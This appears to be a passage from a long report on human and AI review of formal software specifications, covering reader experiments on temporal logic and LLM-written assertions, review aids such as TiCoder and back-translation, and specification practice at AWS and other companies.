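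The tendency to approve specifications did not recur in the later experiment. Part of it may have come from the answer options in the earlier experiment, where people who noticed that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong kind of fault were marked wrong. This could not happen in the later experiment because the only options were "valid" and "invalid".

### Misreadings by people who know the notation

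Experience with a notation reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their research after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining linear temporal logic (LTL) in a talk and nobody spotted it, even though the audience partly knew the logic. LTL has words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", but no time limits.

One study tested students on a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used or studied linear temporal logic (LTL), most of whom worked in formal methods. The questions were about simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The researchers got 15% wrong when translating formulas into English, and the students got just under a quarter wrong. Error rates were higher when translating English into formulas, at 28% for the researchers and 47% for the students.

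One task was to specify that the red light is on in exactly one state. A typical wrong answer was:

```text
eventually (Red and next (always (not Red)))
```

This specification allows the light to flash many times, although it looks as if it allows only one flash. "Eventually" can refer to any moment, including the last time the light is on, so the light may also come on before then. Two formal-methods researchers and 15 students made this kind of mistake. In a specification for a program that should send a payment exactly once, the same mistake would allow a program that sends it five times.

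Another common misreading concerned "until". In LTL, "Red until Blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but half of one class thought that red could stay on for ever. Someone might therefore specify that an alarm sounds until a person acknowledges it, without realising that this requires somebody to acknowledge it eventually, which no alarm can guarantee.

The formulas were abstract, and participants had no tool to show them what a formula allows. Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool would not catch every mistake, because the system and the formula may contain the same mistake.

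### Python programmers and AI-written assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to reviewing AI-written specifications. The 86 participants all knew Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each judged ten postconditions, written as Python assertions, for short functions from a standard set of programming exercises. For each judgment, they saw a description of the function, its code, and a postcondition generated by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They were told to assume the code was correct. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would reject at least one correct result.

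Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither their programming experience nor how often they had written assertions made a detectable difference.

The widest gap was for a function called `common`, which returns the sorted, unique elements that two lists share. Participants saw one of these assertions, where `ret` is the function's result:

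```python
# Correct: 92% judged it rightly
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

# Incorrect: 10% judged it rightly
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion builds a list of the expected elements and compares it with the result, `ret`. Suppose `l1` is 1, 1, 2 and `l2` is 1, 4. The right result is a list with a single 1. The assertion keeps both copies of 1 from `l1`, because 1 is in `l2` and appears once in `ret`. It then compares the right result with the list 1, 1 and fails.

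The assertion looks right because each requirement in the description has a matching piece of code. `sorted` covers the ordering, `value in l2` covers "common", and `ret.count(value) == 1` seems to cover "unique". But that last condition counts copies in the result, not in the list the assertion is building. The assertion also passes both examples in the function's description, since neither repeats an element in `l1`.

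Kaufman and colleagues watched ten more programmers think aloud. Many compared an assertion with the description clause by clause. They often worked through an input that would break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. In the main experiment, people spent an average of 123 seconds on incorrect assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted.

The pattern varied by function. For one that checks whether brackets match, 82% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion as incorrect, but only 18% recognised the correct one as correct. So people also reject a correct assertion if it looks odd.

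Plain-language explanations did not help overall, even when they described the assertion exactly. Explanations that left out part of what the assertion required made participants less accurate than exact explanations did, and raised their confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 with no explanation. Explanations that were wrong in other ways had no such clear effect.

If 10 of every 100 specifications were wrong, reviewers as accurate as those in this experiment would approve about 5 of the wrong ones and 67 of the 90 right ones. About 7% of the approved specifications would then be wrong, compared with 10% before the review, and the reviewers would have rejected the other 23 right ones.

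### Would people notice a weak specification?

Kaufman and colleagues' experiment counted weak assertions, which can accept wrong results, as correct. For AI-written code, these are more dangerous than assertions that reject right results. Someone may discover the latter mistake when the intended code can't be proved correct, but a weak assertion doesn't block that proof.

A function that always returns the empty list satisfies both the correct and the incorrect assertion for `common`, so an AI system could prove this useless function correct against either one. The correct assertion is weak in the same way as the Dafny specification for shared elements that expert reviewers had labelled "strong".

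Participants rated how completely each assertion described the function. For correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of deliberately introduced bugs that each assertion could detect. They conclude that developers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. But the rank correlation was only 0.18 (1 would mean perfect agreement), so a rating is weak evidence of how strong any particular assertion is.

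A study with better-trained readers reached a more favourable result, but it relied on ratings alone. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecSyn*, built a tool that uses a language model to write specifications for existing C code. They asked 17 graduate students, all trained in the specification language, to rate specifications for 14 functions from 1 to 5. The students did not know which came from SpecSyn, which from three rival tools and which from people. The table compares their ratings with a separate measurement of how many of the human-written specifications each tool's output covered, across 50 programs:

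| Source | Average rating for capturing what the function should do | Share of human-written specifications covered |
|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 4.07 | 76% |
| People | 3.95 | 100% by definition |

The students noticed when a specification covered very little. But they rated SpecGen, SpecSyn and the human-written specifications about equally, although SpecGen's output missed on average 40% of what people had specified. The researchers chose the 14 functions from those for which every tool had produced something. These may have been easier than the rest, so the real differences on them may have been smaller.

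A rating is weaker evidence than a test of accuracy because no rating can be marked wrong. A student who overlooks a missing clause gives a high rating, and so does a student who checks carefully and finds nothing missing. To distinguish these students, researchers would have to include specifications with known faults and count how many faults each student finds. Kaufman and colleagues' participants also remained steadily confident, which is another reason not to treat approval as a sign of correctness.

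### How far do these results carry over?

Most participants were not specialists in specification, and specialists would probably do better. Siu and colleagues report that experiments in Vinter's *Evaluating formal specifications* (1998) found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training. The subjects were computer scientists who knew Z, an older specification language, and even they sometimes relied on habits from everyday language. Siu and colleagues also summarise another study of Z, in which students on a specification course interpreted 89% of symbols correctly but only 63% of incomplete operations.

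The people who are best at writing specifications may not be the best at reading them. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are trained to look for behaviour that obeys the rules but defeats their purpose.

The notation matters too, because a reader of temporal logic has to imagine every sequence of events that a formula allows. Postconditions in Lean or Dafny usually relate one input to one output, as Python assertions do, so Kaufman and colleagues' results for Python assertions are a better guide to them than results for temporal logic. But those assertions were single statements about small functions, whereas seL4's abstract specification has 4,900 lines, and a reader has to remember definitions from one part while checking another.

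In other ways the experiments were easier than real work. The game's rules and the function descriptions told participants exactly what the specification should achieve, whereas engineers often have to work out the intent as they go. But engineers know their own systems, can take days over a review, and have more to lose from a mistake than a few dollars of payment.

People can also use tools to check a specification. Some search for a bad result that the specification allows, which is the step people tended to skip. With others, people don't have to read formulas at all. Developers using TiCoder answer questions about tests, and in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), people label example runs as acceptable or not.

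Review by colleagues helps less if they all find the same mistake plausible. Only 10% of participants recognised the fault in the assertion for `common`. At that rate, seven people would have to check the assertion separately for a better than even chance that at least one of them noticed the fault.

### What a study of professional reviewers would have to measure

The most useful experiment would test premise 3 directly by comparing the effort of checking a specification with the effort of reading the code. Researchers could take a large system that has both, introduce the same mistakes into each, such as a missing permission check or a payment that can go out twice, and give some engineers the specification and others the code. They would compare how many mistakes each group found, how long it took, and how often it reported a mistake that wasn't there. They would have to count these false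 alarms because a reviewer who rejects everything finds every mistake.

The mistakes would have to include missing clauses and preconditions that exclude necessary inputs, since a proof cannot expose these. Some of the missing clauses should be requirements that users of the system know about but that appear in no document. The engineers should have their usual tools and colleagues. Most of the specification should be right, because people may become less watchful when faults are rare. About half of what participants saw was wrong in both the Python experiment and the temporal-logic experiment by Siu and colleagues.

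Such a study would need about 93 independent judgements in each group to tell reliably whether reviewers find 70% of mistakes in a specification but only 50% in code. It would need more if each engineer judged several mistakes.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* describes an experiment, still only planned in November 2026, that would answer part of the question. Software engineers who know neither Lean nor CTT, and AI models from two companies, would read five specifications that each exist in both formal languages. The results could show which language is easier to read, but not whether reading a specification in either one takes a reviewer less effort than reading the code, because no group would read the code.

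## Should a person write the specification or approve a draft?

People who misjudge specifications written by others might do better to write their own. But few people know a formal language, and models can produce drafts quickly. People and AI systems can divide the work in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who decides what the software should do | What the person must notice | What can go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
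| A person writes | The person | Their own slips in the notation | Cases the person never considered |
| A person writes and an AI system criticises | The person | Which criticisms point to real gaps | Cases that neither of them considered |
| A model drafts and a person approves | The model, within the limits of the request | Wrong or missing clauses in plausible text | Plausible misreadings and omissions |
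| A model drafts and other models audit | The model, within the limits of the request | Nothing, once the request is written | Mistakes the models share, and anything the request left out |

An AI critic can be useful even when it guesses the intent wrongly. Abu Nassar and Farchi (2026), in *Enhancing Formal Software Specification with Artificial Intelligence*, describe a simulation of how knowledge spreads in an organisation. In the specification, written in English with some mathematical notation, a player adds links between inventors at each stage. An AI reviewer pointed out that the text left unclear whether the links lasted, and recommended keeping them. The human author decided they should disappear after each stage. If a model had drafted the specification, the author might have received a simulation with permanent links without learning that there had been a choice.

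Resolving such points before generating any code took about 20 minutes, and the program then appeared to work on the first try. Fixing an earlier version by examining its results had taken about six times as long. Practice may explain part of the difference, since the author had already built the simulation once.

### The case for authorship

Writing a specification forces a person to make decisions. For example, someone who specifies the removal of duplicates has to say whether to keep one copy of a repeated number. Someone who approves a draft sees only the interpretation the model chose and may never think of the other. However, a tool can prompt people to make such decisions directly, without having to write the specification.

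A person can also write a specification independently of the code, whereas a model that drafts one from a program may copy the program's bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tests for this by giving models a written requirement and incorrect code, without telling them that the code is wrong. A specification counts as "misled" if it follows the faulty code and verification passes. Verification should fail if the specification is faithful to the requirement, so a tool that keeps revising the specification until verification passes tends to make it match the bug.

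Developers can get some of this independence from a model by withholding the code while it drafts the specification. A human author who has just read the code is not fully independent either. But if one model writes both the specification and the code, the same misreading of the request can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed.

### The case for approval

Even specialists find formal logic easier to read than to write. In tests by Greenman and colleagues, researchers made mistakes nearly twice as often when writing temporal-logic formulas as when reading them. Requiring people to write their own specifications would also exclude most people who know what the software is for, such as nurses or accountants.

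Students do better with a model's help. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), all 14 students passed a Dafny exercise with a model, and only five passed without one. Even with the model, they scored lower on specification than on implementation. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that seven master's students succeeded more often, and faster, with a tool that drafted preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. But their exercises came with tests that passed only if the specification was right, and someone reviewing a specification for new software has no such tests.

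Models can also widen a specification's coverage. Abu Nassar and Farchi found that the human author thought of the high-level invariants, while the AI often proposed correct lower-level ones. But this gives the reviewer more text to check, and a long list of correct clauses can make a specification look complete when an important one is missing.

### How much does approval improve a set of drafts?

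A rough illustration shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose that 56% of a model's drafts are right, as AI auditors judged for real GitHub issues. Suppose also that a reviewer approves 74% of the right ones and 51% of the wrong ones, as Python programmers did with single assertions. Then:

```text
share of approved specifications that are right
  = (0.56 × 0.74) / (0.56 × 0.74 + 0.44 × 0.51)
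  ≈ 65%
```

The next table follows 1,000 drafts. It assumes that every reviewer must approve a draft and that reviewers err independently.

| Reviewers | Right drafts approved | Wrong drafts approved | Share of approved drafts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 560 | 440 | 56% |
| 1 | 414 | 224 | 65% |
| 2 | 307 | 114 | 73% |
| 8 | 50 | 2 | 96% |

It takes eight reviewers to pass 95%, and between them they would reject 91% of the right drafts.

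The inputs come from different tasks, so these figures do not predict the results of any real project. The programmers' study did not count omissions as errors, but omissions were the most common fault in the trial by Ma and colleagues, and reviewers might miss them even more often than other errors. Reviewers' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because a plausible mistake tends to fool many people, and a second reviewer who always made the same mistakes as the first would add nothing.

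Better drafts or better reviewing would help more than extra reviewers. If 90% of drafts were right, about 93% of those approved by a single reviewer of the same quality would be right. With the original drafts, an aid that cut the approval rate for wrong drafts from 51% to 20% would raise the share of approved drafts that are right from 65% to about 82%.

Whether it is better to approve a draft than to write the specification also depends on how often people write specifications correctly. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, researchers wrote 72% of their formulas correctly and students 53%. These figures fall on either side of 65%, but the tasks are too different to show which approach is better.

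### Asking people about concrete cases

Some aids change what the reviewer has to judge. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, built TiCoder, which asks people about examples:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the user's request.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that splits the candidates most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, and asks the user whether the test is right.
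4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and can then ask about another test.

Suppose a user requests a function that recognises sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. TiCoder might present `aa_bb_cc` for the user to accept or reject. A user who had only two sequences in mind would reject it, and TiCoder would then discard every program that accepts that string.

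Fakhoury and colleagues tested this on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five, or say that none was correct. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when TiCoder asked them yes-or-no questions. When it asked them to supply the expected output instead, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement over working without it. One question concerned the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer gave 3.

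A wrong answer makes TiCoder discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. Part of the improvement probably came from having fewer programs to compare, since correct answers removed one or two of the five.

TiCoder's questions produce approved tests, not a complete specification. Because TiCoder looks for cases where the candidates disagree, it can easily miss a mistake they all share. Monty, the tool in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, applies the same idea to formal assertions. For a Java method that inserts an element into a list, two candidate assertions differed when the element was `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, so Monty generated a question about that case. In the evaluation, a program with access to the right answers replied in place of real users.

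### Reading the specification back in plain language

Another aid translates the formal text back into ordinary language. The following Dafny specification is for a method that should remove the front element of an array:

```dafny
method DropFirst(items: array<int>) returns (rest: array<int>)
  requires items.Length >= 1
  ensures rest[..] == items[..items.Length - 1]
```

A model that had not seen the request described the result as all elements except the last, which exposes the mistake. The example is adapted from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that uses one model to translate the specification and another to compare the translation with the request. The score is the average of the share of correct specifications accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. On Dafny specifications, the tool scored 93%. A single model that saw both the request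 and the specification scored 84%, or 89% when it was also given a list of harmless rewordings and typical errors.

The translator has to work without the request, because the tool caught 6 to 9 percentage points fewer of the wrong specifications when the translator had access to it. The benefit also depends on which model makes the comparison. With the strongest model Amster and colleagues tried, a variant of the tool did about as well as a single well-informed prompt. They tested only models, not people.

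Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tried back-translation on people. Users read a plain-language restatement of a temporal-logic formula and either accepted it or explained what was wrong. In one example, a projector blind had to stay closed for five minutes, and the restatement made it obvious that the formula required it to be closed only at some point in that time.

Users accepted a specification in 202 of 280 sessions (72%), and in at least 92.5% of sessions with the four strongest models. But users can accept a wrong specification. In a separate audit, experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted specifications, but an automated judge had accepted those, not the users. Kaufman and colleagues did measure people's accuracy, and found that exact plain-language explanations of Python assertions did not help overall. A plain-language restatement may work best when the mistake changes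 an obvious word, such as "always", and less well when the reader has to work out what an accurate sentence implies.

Other aids have been tested less on people. A tool can run the specification on sample inputs or show a counterexample, meaning a wrong result that the specification accepts. It can also have a model search for a bad program that satisfies the specification, a form of red-teaming. ARIA is funding tools of this kind for auditors. The closest human test is the drawing experiment by Hurley and colleagues, which found no significant benefit, but participants had to think of the bad examples themselves. So far researchers have mostly used such searches to filter specifications automatically, which does not show how much they help a human reviewer.

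### Can other models do the checking?

If models could audit drafts reliably, people would only have to write the request. But models often make the same mistakes. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short functions and had four AI tools review each function five times, without a specification. One function broke a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury cannot be the main diagnosis, and all four tools missed this every time. In a function for aircraft fuel reserves, all five of Claude's reviews described the wrong values as the official ones, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. These were small, contrived experiments on code review, but a model that audits specifications has the same problem with any rule that it has not learned and that is missing from the request.

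Voting among drafts can reinforce a shared mistake. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, had a model write 30 specifications for one function, which returns the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Five drafts were right, but eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists, so a vote would choose the faulty version.

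Their remedy is to build two artificial languages from fragments of the model's own drafts. The languages differ in structure, so the model can't express the same idea in the same way in both. The model writes the specification once in each, and the system accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative they tried, this raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were right by 12.0% on one set of programming exercises and 42.9% on another. A disagreement between the two versions can also reveal an ambiguity in the request, which a person can then settle.

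Comparing independent versions introduces its own errors. The system in *SpecGuard* (2026) formalises a task description and a test separately, then tries to connect them. In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 69% arose in the connecting step, 20% came from incorrect or overly narrow specifications, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

### Authors and approvers in practice

In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to formalise the main theorems of a paper with 30 pages of new, unreviewed arguments. Claude wrote the definitions and theorem statements as well as the proofs. People reviewed the definitions and statements over dozens of rounds, and this review was the main human bottleneck.

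Claude often swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like turning "every lock has a key that opens it" into "one key opens every lock". Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real attackers would, which made the security theorems weaker than they appeared. The team found most of the problems only after building a tool that showed the Lean text beside the English.

Dalal now recommends writing the definitions and statements by hand and using the model only for proofs. The project took one to two times as long as writing the paper, whereas formalisation commonly takes ten times as long. The time saved only weakly supports approving a draft over writing the specification, because a model can write the proofs no matter who wrote the statements.

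In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, the online-banking study, Farchi reviewed the specification instead of the code, which he left unread. He wrote the rules for transfers in English and mathematics, and ChatGPT pointed out ambiguities, such as whether a balance could become negative. ChatGPT then translated the rules into Z, an established specification language. The translation identified the user making a transfer but did not require that user to own the account, so people could spend other people's money. The proof that transfers conserve the total could not expose this error, because the total stays the same whoever owns the accounts. Farchi noticed the omission on review and restored the ownership rule from his own version.

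Having a person write the specification and an AI criticize it still left a gap. The published proof gives separate formulas for the new balances of the source and target accounts, and these conflict if someone transfers money from an account to itself, which the written rules do not forbid. A proof checker would have rejected that argument, but this was an ordinary written proof. Also, nobody proved that the code satisfied the specification.

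Evidence from both projects supports having a person write down the important requirements before seeing a draft. A model can then translate them into formal logic, and the person can check the translation against requirements they wrote independently. This keeps the main advantages of writing the specification by hand without requiring everyone to write formal logic. But the evidence is thin, because both accounts come from people who worked on the projects, and neither can show how many mistakes the reviewers missed.

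*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an automated GitHub workflow that studies a codebase, chooses what to specify, writes the specifications and proves theorems, with almost no human involvement. On three codebases, it produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. But nobody can conclude from the theorems that the drone is safe to fly unless someone who knows what safe flight requires checks that they cover it.

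## Who writes specifications at Amazon Web Services and other companies?

People wrote most of the specifications that companies rely on today, and automated workflows such as Lean Squad are new. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has described its practice in papers since 2014. Engineers who taught themselves a specification language wrote its first specifications. Verification specialists later wrote specifications for the most critical components, and AI systems now draft some.

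### Engineers who taught themselves TLA+

*Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) dates the company's use of formal specification to 2011. Engineers described their designs in TLA+ and used a model checker to look for ways the designs could violate a required property, such as never losing committed data.

Tim Rath created the mechanisms that let the DynamoDB database copy data between data centres and survive failures. He tested them heavily and wrote informal proofs, then took a couple of weeks to learn TLA+ and write a detailed specification. The model checker found a bug that could make the database lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and the shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps.

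Another engineer spent two weeks learning the language and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work.

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, a 2015 version of the account, reports that engineers from entry level upwards got useful results within two to three weeks of starting TLA+, some of them working in their own time. By then seven teams were using TLA+, and it had been useful on ten large systems. These specifications covered designs, and nothing connected them to the code. Engineers who heard about the method usually asked how they would know that the code implemented the verified design, and the article answers that they do not know. If an AI wrote both the code and a proof that it meets the specification, the proof would make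 that connection.

The early learning times for TLA+ now look optimistic. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai wrote that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once its use spread beyond the first teams. Those teams had included people who chose to learn the language, often because they had a difficult design to check.

AWS found a more approachable alternative in P, a language that researchers published in 2013 and AWS has developed since 2019. P describes a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages, which is how most Amazon developers already think of their services. Teams have used P for storage, database and computing services, including when they changed S3, Amazon's storage service, so that a read always returns the latest write. Since 2023, a tool called PObserve has also compared logs from running systems with their P specifications,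 which partly checks whether the code matches the design.

### The storage node whose engineers took over the models

ShardStore is the software that keeps S3's data on individual disks. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, specified it with *reference models*, which are small programs that do the same job as the real components in the simplest possible way. The real index, which records where each piece of data is, uses a complicated structure that is spread across memory and disk and reorganised in the background. Its model is a hash table, a standard way of looking up values by key. In simplified form, it might look like this in Rust, the language of ShardStore itself:

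```rust
struct IndexModel { entries: HashMap<Key, Value> }

impl IndexModel {
    fn put(&mut self, key: Key, value: Value) {
        self.entries.insert(key, value);
    }
    fn get(&self, key: &Key) -> Option<&Value> {
        self.entries.get(key)
    }
}
```

A test program generates random sequences of operations, applies each operation to both the model and the real index, and compares the results. The team tests tens of millions of sequences before every deployment, but this does not prove that the index always matches the model.

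Failures complicate the models. The hash table never loses anything, but a real storage node may lose its most recent writes in a crash, so the team extended the models to define which writes a crash may lose. The team did not model disk errors. After a disk error, it allows the real system to return no data, but never the wrong data.

Formal-methods experts wrote the first models and tests. Two worked full-time for nine months, and a third joined them for three months. They began in specialist modelling languages, including Alloy, and planned to build tools that would check the Rust code against the models. They switched to writing the models in Rust after discussing with the ShardStore engineers who would maintain them. None of the engineers had a background in formal methods. The engineers also use the models as stand-ins for real components in their ordinary tests, so adding a feature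 often means updating a model.

By 2021, engineers without formal-methods training had written 18% of the code for the models and tests. They were also making almost all updates to the models. The work had kept 16 bugs out of production, two of which were mistakes in the reference models. The team was still working on how to validate the parts that interpret messages, route requests and apply business rules.

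### Two authorisation engines

Authorisation software decides whether a user may do something, such as read a file. AWS created Cedar, a language in which application developers write the rules for these decisions. In a to-do list application, one rule might let people do anything with lists they own, and another might forbid interns from creating lists.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers, some of whom were also university researchers, specified the software that applies such rules. They wrote a model of it in Lean that people can read and computers can run. The model allows a request if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. They proved general properties of the model, such as that the order of the rules makes no difference. They wrote the production version separately in Rust because they thought the tools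 for proving Rust code correct were not yet good enough. Every day they run the model and the Rust version on millions of random inputs and compare the answers, a method called *differential testing*.

The proof work exposed four bugs, and testing exposed 21 more. Ten of those 21 were disagreements between the Lean model and the Rust code. When the two disagree, a person has to decide which one is wrong. In one case, the model had rejected a valid internet address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a piece of text differently, because one symbol on the screen can consist of several stored characters. Nobody had settled how the feature should measure length, and the team removed it after concluding that it would confuse users.

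Cedar also increases the number of people who write formal rules. An application developer who writes a Cedar policy states precisely who may do what, without needing to know Lean. AWS has built a tool that can prove whether two sets of policies allow exactly the same requests, so a developer can reorganise the rules without accidentally changing anyone's access.

The main AWS authorisation engine is older than Cedar and handles more than a billion requests a second for over 200 services. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues spent four years replacing it with a verified engine that behaves the same way. The team included K. Rustan M. Leino, who created Dafny, and several academic researchers who worked at Amazon at the time. The old engine had no formal specification, so the team reconstructed one from its Java code and documentation.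 They then wrote a new engine in Dafny, proved that it met the specification, and translated it into Java.

They checked the specification in several stages:

1. They wrote an executable version of the specification and ran it against the old engine, using existing tests and random inputs. This exposed 13 differences, which they corrected.
2. They proved 52 statements that ought to be true of the specification, such as that a rule denying access overrides any rule allowing it.
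3. Throughout 2023 they ran the new engine beside the old one on live requests, at first on 0.1% of a sample and eventually on all of it. The old engine still made the actual decisions. This exposed seven more mismatches.
4. They released eight versions in this way. The last agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, equivalent to about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second.

All seven mismatches came from errors or omissions in the specification, not from the proofs or the tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates and times to keep the specification simple, reasoning that a policy change takes seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But the old engine kept the milliseconds, and they sometimes changed the decision.

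This is unusually direct evidence that the trusted base can contain mistakes. Experts had written the specification, tested it and proved 52 properties of it, yet it contained seven mistakes that were found only with live traffic. The comparison was possible because the old engine's answer to every request counted as correct. A team that specifies a new product has no such reference. The method also copies the old engine's behaviour, including any that nobody intended.

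People also kept reading the code. Many developers who work on the authorization engine are unfamiliar with formal methods, according to *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization*, a talk about AWS's verification of it. Chakarov and colleagues therefore built their own translator, which produces Java that looks as if a person wrote it, and the old engine's operators reviewed that Java before the launch.

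AWS has since verified part of the software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says the proofs so far cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and that AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. People who did not write the specification could then check it. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the model and proofs come to 330,000 lines, which makes the project comparable in scale to seL4.

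### Kiro, where an AI system writes the first draft

Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at AWS, described two challenges with specifications in an interview, *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (Werner, 2026). The first is enabling people without specialist knowledge to build and understand them. The second is getting groups of people to agree on rules and what they mean, which Amazon found hard when settling the details of its own access policies. An AI system that drafts specifications helps mainly with the first challenge.

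Kiro is AWS's tool for building software with AI agents. According to Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?*, its agent writes what the company calls a full specification before it writes any code. Kiro's *Requirements-First* says that the user's role is to review the requirements for completeness and revise them with the agent. The text is in English and follows a pattern such as "when this happens, the system shall do that". It is therefore closer to a careful set of requirements than to a specification in a formal language, and anyone who can describe the software can take part.

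In Software Engineering Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026), Brooker describes how an AWS team used this process for a driver that lets Java programs use one of the company's databases. One requirement was that every attempt to connect must include an authorisation token. Kiro can turn a requirement like this into a property and test it on thousands or millions of input combinations. AWS has also used Kiro to build a new part of the infrastructure that runs its AI models. Like Kleppmann, Brooker expects that for much software people will review the specification instead of the code.

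Kiro's property-based tests provide weaker evidence than a proof. Kiro's own documentation says that they are not formal verification, although a trade-press headline, SiliconANGLE's *AWS Kiro accelerates software development by proving code correctness* (2026), suggests otherwise. The documentation also warns users about properties that are too weak.

In May 2026 AWS added a step that looks for faults in the requirements. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates the requirements into logic, and an automatic solver helps find contradictions, gaps and ambiguities. The user sees each problem as a question with two possible answers, similar to TiCoder's questions about tests, and doesn't have to read any logic. Users may let another language model choose the answers, in which case the tool can resolve an ambiguity without a person deciding what the software should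 do.

### Three other ways to divide the work

Cheng Huang, who had written TLA+ specifications by hand for a decade, had an AI system specify existing code at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. *AI revolution in distributed systems* (2025) describes how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, first planned the analysis of one feature, then read the code and wrote a TLA+ specification. According to Computer Things' *AI is a gamechanger for TLA+ users*, the work exposed a bug in the production system. Huang judged that the result "rivals human work". His team then packaged the process as *Lamport Agent* (2025) and demonstrated it on a file system from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Huang could judge the draft because of his experience, which most engineers who might use such a tool lack.

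Microsoft's researchers had an easier source for the specifications of their verified parsers and cryptography, because this software implements published standards. Chakarov and colleagues note that most verified software does the same, which gives the specification writer reliable documentation. EverParse, a Microsoft Research tool, generates verified parsers from descriptions of message formats, written in a language called 3D that resembles type declarations in C. In 2024 Microsoft researchers presented 3DGen, in which AI agents draft these descriptions from standards documents and sample messages. 3DGen also generates test messages, so that people can compare the draft with an existing program that reads the same format. The researchers tried it on 20 internet formats. Using a narrow language like 3D helps because a tool can analyse everything the AI system can write in it.

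Railway companies have trained their own engineers instead. Engineers at the supplier Matra Transport used the B method to develop the safety-critical software for Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which has run without drivers since it opened in 1998. They began with an abstract model of what the software must do and added detail in steps until a tool could translate the model into the programming language Ada. At each step they proved that the more detailed version was consistent with the one before. They wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which the tool translated into about 86,000 lines of Ada. They reported that later testing found no bugs in the proved software. The engineers had to write the design in B as well as the specification, and AI systems could now take over the design work.

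### Which software gets a specification, and in what language?

The three AWS projects that published line counts all have specifications much shorter than their code:

| System | Who wrote the specification | Lines of specification | Lines of code it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShardStore | Specialists first, then the system's engineers | 450 | 44,048 |
| Cedar | Cedar's own developers | 1,673 | 11,579, leaving out the parser, which has no model |
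| AWS authorisation engine | Specialists | About 1,100 in the first executable version | 2,751 in Dafny |

ShardStore's ratio of about 1% understates how much specification it has, because some of the rules about crashes are in another 8,400 lines of test code that compare the models with the real system. The authorisation engine's specification is about 40% as long as its code, which is much closer to the ratio for seL4.

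None of these projects covers much of Amazon's code. The authorisation engine is about 3,300 lines of Java, but more than 200 services depend on it. Companies choose components like this because they have clear boundaries and a mistake in them could expose or destroy customers' data. Bornholt and colleagues concentrated on parts whose interfaces had become stable, which made the models easier to maintain. These choices fit Dodds's list of software that is easy to specify. Simple, general properties cover the most code. Cook says that Amazon's security team has introduced a company-wide analysis that checks, for example, that services never log passwords and other credentials.

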